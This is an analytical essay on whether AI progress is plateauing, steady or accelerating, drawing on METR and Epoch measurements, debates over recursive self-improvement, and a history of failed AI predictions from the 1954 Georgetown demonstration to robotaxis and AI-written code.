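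One of the two arguments that remain strong is that progress depends on answers a computer can check. MirrorCode and proofs are both tasks of that kind. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of employees. METR's results on tasks that need judgment have improved, but only from poor to borderline. Models may keep getting better at checkable work while their judgment improves slowly, and many people would experience that as a plateau.

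The other is that today's models hardly learn from experience. Epoch had models play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, repeatedly, and as of July 2026 it saw little evidence that they improved with practice, as people usually do in a new job. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model notes on its earlier attempts or by training a new version, but both are clumsy substitutes. This weakness limits what models can do at any given time but doesn't stop the next model from being better, so it is an argument for a ceiling somewhere above the present level rather than for an imminent halt.

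### AI100 on the limits to scaling

A recent warning came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the 12 main conclusions of the project's November 2026 report. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and computing power, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning.

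Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. One of the panel's 12 members was Peter Norvig, whose textbook describes how earlier methods reached their limits. The panel described one method reaching its limits and named the likely replacements, though the headline could suggest that it expects progress to stop. It gave no date for checking the claim. Its last conclusion is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the previous five.

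Limits on computing power matter less if training each model takes less of it. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Eight months later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, matched its ECI score with about 10²⁵, roughly a seventh as many. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and a developer can save computation by training on the outputs of stronger models, though someone has to train those models first. But even a threefold reduction would be large for eight months.

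A shortage of text is harder to overcome, because people cannot produce another internet's worth of writing. Reinforcement learning needs less text but works best on tasks whose answers can be checked, so a shortage could slow progress on other tasks first. The uneven results on tasks that require judgment are consistent with this, but it is too early to tell whether data is the cause.

Past plateaus all ended when researchers found another method, but that took more than 20 years in machine translation and 17 in neural networks. Reasoning models arrived before most people had noticed that pre-training was slowing down, which was partly luck. Far more people are looking for the next method now than in 1970, so a wait of decades seems unlikely, but a wait of a few years is quite possible.

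A fall in funding could do more damage than the failure of any one method. Constantin quotes the panel's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. If investors lost patience, developers would have to cut back on training, reasoning and experiments with new ideas all at once. That would slow every route to better AI, which the disappointing models of 2024 did not do. The cut would probably be less severe than the one British universities faced in 1973, because developers have paying customers and the universities did not.

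## Whether the pace has been steady

Even when AI progress doesn't stop, it can change speed, and a forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster thinks it follows. Four simple shapes, with invented yearly scores, show how far apart the choices are:

| Shape | Score in years 1 to 5 | What happens each year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | The same amount is added |
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | The score doubles |
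| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 9, 17, 29, 44, 62 | Growth is nearly exponential at first, then fades |
| Faster than exponential | 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | The percentage gain keeps growing |

The last row follows the hyperbola 60/(6 − t), which becomes infinite in year 6. Forecasters use such curves to model growth that feeds on itself, knowing that the curves must fail before they become infinite.

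A stack of S-curves, in which several methods each take off and level off at different times, is more flexible and can match any row of the table for a while.

A steady pace means a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For METR's time horizons, it usually means a constant doubling time, which is a straight line on a log scale.

### From seven months to 3.6

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. A doubling time of 7 months therefore means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.6 months means about 10 times. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.4 doublings, or 3.7 years at the slower pace and 1.9 years at the faster one.

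In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time at about 7 months for the years since 2019. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of about 3.6 months by Kinniment and colleagues. Some of the difference is real acceleration, but METR also changed its tasks in between, and estimates that start from a later year leave out the slow early period.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the enlarged suite that January, shows the effect of the tasks most clearly. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth between them was faster. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as that of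 the original GPT-4, which is one doubling every 187 days. On the new tasks, it was 61 times as long, or one doubling every 148 days.

METR considers the new suite better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measures a slightly different trend. People had been timed on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The November suite changed the mix again, so the 3.6-month figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones either.

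Estimates over short periods are even less stable. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR's doubling time since 2023 fell to 122.6 days, with a range of 99.6 to 149.1, according to *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter. The newsletter's own estimate of the doubling time since 2024 rose from 89 days to 100. Its estimate for the latest six months alone was 45.5 days, which implies growth of about 260 times a year and is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

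An exponential can also fit the data well even if the pace of growth changed. METR's original exponential had an R² of 0.98, so it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. But if a series rises at a steady rate and that rate doubles exactly halfway through, a single straight line through evenly spaced points still has an R² of about 0.97. METR's high R² was therefore good evidence of rapid growth over six years but weak evidence that the pace had been constant.

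### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

A fairer way to choose between curves is to test how well each one predicts results that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way in April 2026, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential and a hyperbola.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

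The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The horizons were plotted as logarithms, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the best description of their growth was one steady exponential followed by a steeper one.

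WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The acceleration may therefore be limited to skills that developers train for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

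Reasoning may not be the only cause of the acceleration, either. In the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation on each answer, and Epoch can't separate these causes. On individual measures, several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but we can't use it to predict whether progress will now hold its new speed or keep accelerating.

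It was also a poor test for a slowdown, because none of the eight curves was an S-curve and five could only bend upwards.

### The case for an S-curve

Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani had argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

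The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the difference is less impressive than it looks, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They fitted their curve directly to the horizons, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. On the unlogged scale, an error of 30 minutes on a three-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as an error of one minute on a two-minute horizon, so the comparison depends mostly on the few newest models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured its errors on the data they had used to fit it.

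A deeper problem is that the left half of an S-curve contains almost no information about where the curve will level off. If x is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached and K is the ceiling, a standard S-curve has the value

h = x/(1 + x/K).

When x is small compared with K, h is almost equal to x whatever the ceiling is:

| Exponential (x) | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 2,000 |
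|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 667 |

Even at its turning point, where x equals K, an S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by that much. A forecaster can therefore pass the turning point without being able to see it, or see one that isn't there because the estimates for two or three models were a little low.

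The simple S-curve can be tested because it levels off at twice its value at the turning point, in this case June 2025. On the old tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released shortly after, so the ceiling should be between about 3.1 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on those tasks, though with a very wide range. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra. The change of tasks accounts for some of that rise but not most of it, so the simple S-curve was wrong.

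Ge and colleagues' main proposal is more interesting. They treat capability as a product of two S-curves, one for the base model, b, and one for reasoning, r:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

The two γs are constants fitted to the data. Before reasoning models arrive, r is zero and capability depends only on the base model. Afterwards, improvements in reasoning multiply the base model's capability. On their estimates, the base model passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. If so, a period of rapid growth could consist of one method levelling off as another took over, which fits the history of machine translation and speech recognition well.

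They also prove a theorem about a simpler product, in which every factor is an S-curve growing from the start. Growth in such a product slows each time a factor levels off. With three factors that each double every year, the product would grow eightfold a year, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stop. METR's doubling times have become shorter, so AI progress has not followed this pattern. The fitted version doesn't have this problem because reasoning arrives late and adds to growth when it does.

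The fitted version roughly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. On a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of under three hours would have grown to about five and a half hours by June 2026. Reasoning, then at its turning point, could at most double that. The base model could at most double it again, and would probably add much less, because it had passed its own turning point 18 months earlier. In this version, the horizon should therefore level off between 11 and 22 hours.

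Opus 4.6 was already at the bottom of that range in February, and by November the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. Newsroom America reports that METR's updated chart still shows exponential improvement in some abilities. Estimates of the longest horizons are imprecise, and only five months have passed since the curves were supposed to diverge. But the results so far are above METR's original exponential curve and even further above the flattening one.

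Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and did not claim to have a reliable forecast themselves. They said that progress would plateau unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. That condition makes the idea of a plateau hard to refute, because a believer can treat any continued growth as the start of a new S-curve. If there was such a breakthrough in 2026, the obvious candidate is AI's contribution to AI research.

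### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

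METR relied on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new pace is about 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

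Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading.

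METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers. According to METR, the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The published case therefore rests largely on one index that Anthropic calculates itself, and on a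 careful evaluator's statement that more evidence exists.

Much of the rise in the index coincides with Mythos Preview, a model from a new and apparently larger class. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's scores, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its trend implied, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch's.

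Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace before or after, but thinks the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that improve AI faster still.) In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

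Another pseudonymous writer there proposed a different cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, nostalgebraist pointed out that the acceleration of 2024 was really at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace had roughly doubled once. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

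This explanation is attractive because it needs no new cause and fits METR's finding that other factors helped to start the acceleration. It also explains why the figure for all developers is lower, since OpenAI's faster progress was already part of the earlier period. However, METR judges from the redacted evidence that AI assistance is now the main reason for the acceleration. Anthropic's pace should stay near 29 points a year or fall if the company has only caught up on a method, but it should keep rising if AI assistance is the cause and builds on itself.

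The one later measurement is an AECI of 186.3 for an internal Anthropic model, which Seth Lifland (2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*) noticed in an Anthropic post of 4 December. The best model on sale, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and at 29 points a year that gap is about three months of progress. Another commenter calculated that the new score was on trend with the previous two releases. One score can't settle whether the pace has been steady, but this one shows no sign of a slowdown.

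### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, drew the most dramatic conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

She first considers what it would take to double the pace of progress. Capability grows both because developers train with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four without adding computing power faster, better methods would have to contribute three units instead of one. If methods originally contributed two units out of three, they would have to contribute five to bring the total to six, or 2.5 times as much as before.

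Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the size of the speed-up, she gets a range of four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and researchers have already been using them up faster for months. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

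Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4, the figure METR got from all developers, the same calculation gives only about three times as much labour before the correction for harder ideas. The staff reports are separate evidence, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. The last step, from a large speed-up to a growing one, is the least certain. Cotra's argument implies that AI has to multiply researchers' labour by more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. For progress to accelerate further, each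 new model has to add to that labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder.

### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

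A simplified model shows how much a feedback loop's effect depends on its strength. Suppose an improvement of one unit lets AI contribute a further r units, which lead to another r² units, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − r) units. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach r = 1 has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, and would add only 11 to 25% to the original improvement. With an r of 0.9, the total would be ten times the original, and with an r of 1 it would have no limit. Naam's model is more elaborate, but in it, too, a feedback loop can be real and useful without leading to an explosion.

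Naam's reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings have weakened that argument, since a doubled pace is a large acceleration, though still not a runaway one. Naam expects progress to be very rapid compared with almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

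After METR's assessment came out, Naam called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the best evidence while saying it would soon reach the threshold for doubled progress. By then he could also cite OpenAI's internal data, in which agents' task lengths had grown more slowly than benchmark trends implied. Those data measure something closer to useful research work than AECI does.

Naam and Cotra agree on more than their titles suggest, since both expect ideas to get harder to find and think AI already helps. The published evidence supports Cotra's view that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Her extrapolation also requires the speed-up to be growing, which the evidence doesn't yet show, because an estimate averaged over a single year can't distinguish a pace that doubled once from one that is still rising.

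### The answer on different scales

The largest reported acceleration is in pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

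This counts against the idea that pre-training had been exhausted in 2024, since pre-training improved again without help from reasoning. But it doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because one company's code is a narrow sample and nobody knows how much useful ability a fall of 0.01 in loss represents. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

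The pace of progress has roughly doubled since 2023, as measured by the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and it may have doubled a year later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Measured in hours, horizons have grown by a larger amount each year, but that would happen even at a steady exponential rate. WeirdML's scores are consistent with a steady pace. The records for judgment and unaided office work are too short to show whether the pace has been steady.

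Progress in these results is better described as irregular than as steady or accelerating. It has been fairly even for a year or two at a time and has then changed speed, usually when developers found a new way to train models or built a much larger one. Since 2023 the clear changes in speed at the frontier have all been increases, so "accelerating" is a fair summary of the ECI record so far. It is a weaker basis for a forecast, because two or three increases do not determine a smooth curve, and the date and size of the next one depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

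## Famous predictions that failed, in both directions

People have been predicting dates for advances in AI since the 1950s. A forecast is too early if its deadline passes before the event happens, and too late if the event happens before the forecaster thought it could. The best-known failures can show how forecasters go wrong but not how often, because people remember them for having failed.

Collections of failed predictions also tend to favour one direction. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 people, 12 of whom made their forecasts since 2016. Only one of those 12, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was too pessimistic. He expected the press to be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, but GPT-3 came out that year. The list includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, so it would leave out someone who said AI couldn't do something before 2030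 and then saw it happen in 2026.

### The Georgetown translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert, who ran the project for Georgetown University, told reporters that "five, perhaps three, years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact" (quoted in Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). That put the deadline between early 1957 and early 1959.

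The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for "angle" or the word for "coal". The program stored both translations and chose between them by checking a code attached to the ending that followed. The ending *-a* gave "angle" and *-ya* gave "coal". The rules used only neighbouring items, and no entry had more than two translations. The sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

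These limits made the output look better than a more ambitious program's would have. The dictionary contained only translations that suited the chosen sentences, so the English was fluent and needed no editing. Most of the sixty-odd sentences were about organic chemistry, and the program could have handled more of the same kind with a larger dictionary. But reporters preferred the 20 or so on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", for which the team had written special entries. The New York Herald Tribune reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which would mean an 80-fold increase in vocabulary with only about a 17-fold increase in rules.

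Georgetown received no research grant until June 1956. Its new team studied the demonstration's coding for a few months, then abandoned it. By January 1957, the earlier of Dostert's two dates, four groups were trying different methods. Practical systems arrived in the 1970s, for rough translation or for narrow subjects such as weather forecasts. Dostert had hedged his prediction with "may well be", and other researchers at the time were dismissive of the demonstration, which misled mostly reporters and funders.

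### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions in a 1957 lecture, which a journal printed the following January. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces them along with the reasoning behind them. All four had a deadline of ten years:

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
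|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 2026 on a strict reading, with weaker claims for 1976 and 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s, but critics disagree |
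| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet |

When the prediction about the theorem came true depends on how much the computer has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing time to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they designed the proof and had the computer check cases. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, without people designing the proof, though few mathematicians would call the result important. AI proofs from 2026 clearly meet the standard, unless "discover" means that the computer must also think of the theorem.

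It is even harder to say when the music prediction came true. In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but the prediction was about critics.

Simon and Newell were reasoning from a handful of programs. Their own found proofs in logic, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

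By a rough calculation, computers would have had to double in speed about every five months to reach Deep Blue's search speed by the 1967 chess deadline. A leading program of 1957, by Alex Bernstein at IBM, examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or six a second, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. That is 25 doublings, which take 37.5 years if computers double in speed every 18 months. Better software and specially designed chips also contributed to Deep Blue's success. Nobody in 1957 knew how much searching it would take to beat a champion, but a forecaster could have asked and found that there was no good answer.

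### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, observed that the step from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, later wrote a history of what he called first-step fallacies. In each case, researchers had an early success and assumed that more work of the same kind would take them to the goal.

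The second step can be longer even if progress never slows. Suppose a system fails every time at first, and each year's work halves its error rate. It succeeds 90% of the time after a little over three years, but takes 20 years to get down to one failure in a million. A system that succeeds 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but five-sixths of the work remains.

The fallacy Bar-Hillel described is treating an early success as sufficient evidence that the goal will be reached. A first step can still lead further. GPT-3's rambling paragraphs in 2020 were a first step, and much of the later improvement came from more of the same. Several measured steps at a known rate are better evidence than one success, and it also helps to know that the goal doesn't require something the method lacks, but Dostert had neither kind of evidence in 1954.

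Simon never accepted that the predictions had failed. In an email exchange with Rapaport, Simon, by then in his eighties, called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would make again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress, since computers mastered chess and later proved theorems. However, a company or government that had planned on a computer chess champion by 1967 would have been 30 years too early.

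### General intelligence within a generation

In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985, in the middle of the expert-systems boom, the best programs could configure computers but could not tie a shoelace or follow a children's story.

Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, when most compartments were still outside that realm.

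Critics more often quote a 1970 article in Life magazine, in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Keenable notes that Minsky later disputed the quotation. It also fits poorly with the textbook, in which he had allowed a generation just three years earlier. The textbook is fairer evidence because he wrote it himself, and it is enough to show that he expected too much too soon.

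In the early 1960s, Minsky's students wrote programs that solved first-year calculus problems and the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests. People find these problems hard, so it seemed the rest of intelligence would be easier. In 1966 MIT set up a summer project for students to build a large part of a visual system. Computers could not reliably recognise ordinary objects until about half a century later.

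In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the ability to see and move, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people are bad at it, he argued, so it seems to them like the highest form of intelligence.

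Moravec's paradox is a good warning against judging a task by how hard it feels, but it is a poor guide to the order in which AI will master tasks. It suggests that computers should be able to do research mathematics long before they can drive in a city. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while AI did not begin to solve leading mathematical problems until 2026. The supply of training data and the ease of checking answers seem to matter at least as much as how long ago the human skill evolved.

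### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more images than any doctor sees in a career.

Hinton's statement contained a forecast about reading images and advice about a profession, and the advice failed badly. An American who began the usual five years of training in 2016 finished in 2021, during a shortage of radiologists, and in 2025 training programmes offered a record number of places. Also in 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

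By then regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology, and some matched specialists in published tests. But most of these tools looked for only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to report any abnormality on the scan. A network can also lose accuracy in a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in its training data, as image-recognition models did on photographs of chairs lying on their sides. Radiologists also choose scans, perform procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton's argument from experience was sound for a fixed task with plenty of labelled examples, but he applied it to a whole occupation.

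### Self-driving cars

Car executives made some of the most specific forecasts about AI, and many of their deadlines have passed:

| Who | When | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | 2016 | Self-driving cars by the end of the decade | 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Cars without pedals on the streets | 2021 |
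| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Private car ownership all but over in major US cities | 2025 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |

None of these predictions came true on time. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022, and Argo closed. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

Driverless taxis are nevertheless an ordinary sight in parts of the United States. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, according to state figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. In a single week of October, Waymo added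 almost 250 square miles of coverage across five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

These numbers are still tiny next to the forecasts. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city, which add up to at least 3,600 cars. Musk forecast a million, about 280 times as many, for six years earlier. The 51,000 rides a day, about one for every 760 Californians, also fall far short of Zimmer's forecast.

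Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo for one week in October 2026, and Musk declared victory. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally. Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis had depended on software updates turning customers' existing cars into taxis. In December 2026, he said that a hardware bug in the computer chip used in roughly four million older Teslas had left it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth instead of about a third, according to an Electrek report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Tesla had presented that chip at the same event as the robotaxi forecast.

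Carmakers had good reason to think the basic problem was nearly solved. As early as 1995, a Carnegie Mellon car had steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego while researchers worked the pedals. But a successful drive is very weak evidence of a reliable product. If a car has serious failures at random, at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it completes m miles without one is

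P = e^(−rm).

A car that fails once in 10,000 miles would complete a 20-mile demonstration 99.8% of the time. A million such cars, each driving 30 miles a day, would have 3,000 serious failures every day.

Showing that a car is safe also takes an enormous amount of driving. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To be 95% confident that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death, because cars with a higher death rate would have less than a 5% chance of going that far without one. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but a demonstration to journalists covers far too few miles to show that a car is safe.

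The forecasters also wrongly expected a car that customers could buy and use anywhere. Waymo instead limited its service to areas it had mapped and tested, and expanded one city at a time. These limits made the problem smaller, which is partly why Waymo succeeded and why its service has spread so slowly.

### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, that is, by September 2025, and might be writing practically all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged in autumn 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true, though AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's own staff were adding to its software. Keenable cites estimates that AI wrote 25 to 30% of code at other major companies.

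Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and how wrong he was depends on that. His prediction was clearly too early for the world's programmers as a whole. At the leading AI companies, AI was writing most of the code by late 2026, so he may have been wrong by about a year. He seems to have generalised from the people around him, who had the best tools and the most reason to use them.

The share of code AI writes is also a misleading measure of how much work it does. Redwood Research mentions that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20 to 40% faster with Claude, as one would expect if typing code is a small part of the job. Suppose typing takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI removes nine-tenths of that. The whole job then takes 73% as long, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI writes 90% of the code.

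Anthropic's larger forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, is not quite due. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Progress has been faster than that, since the best models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. The 6% now looks too low, though the forecast may still prove wrong.

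### What Dreyfus said about chess

Bar-Hillel saw the first-step fallacy in other people and then made the opposite mistake. In 1960 he asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, since it would need an encyclopaedia's worth of ordinary knowledge. He was right that translation needs such knowledge, but he did not foresee that a program could learn it from billions of sentences. Today's language models handle his example easily.

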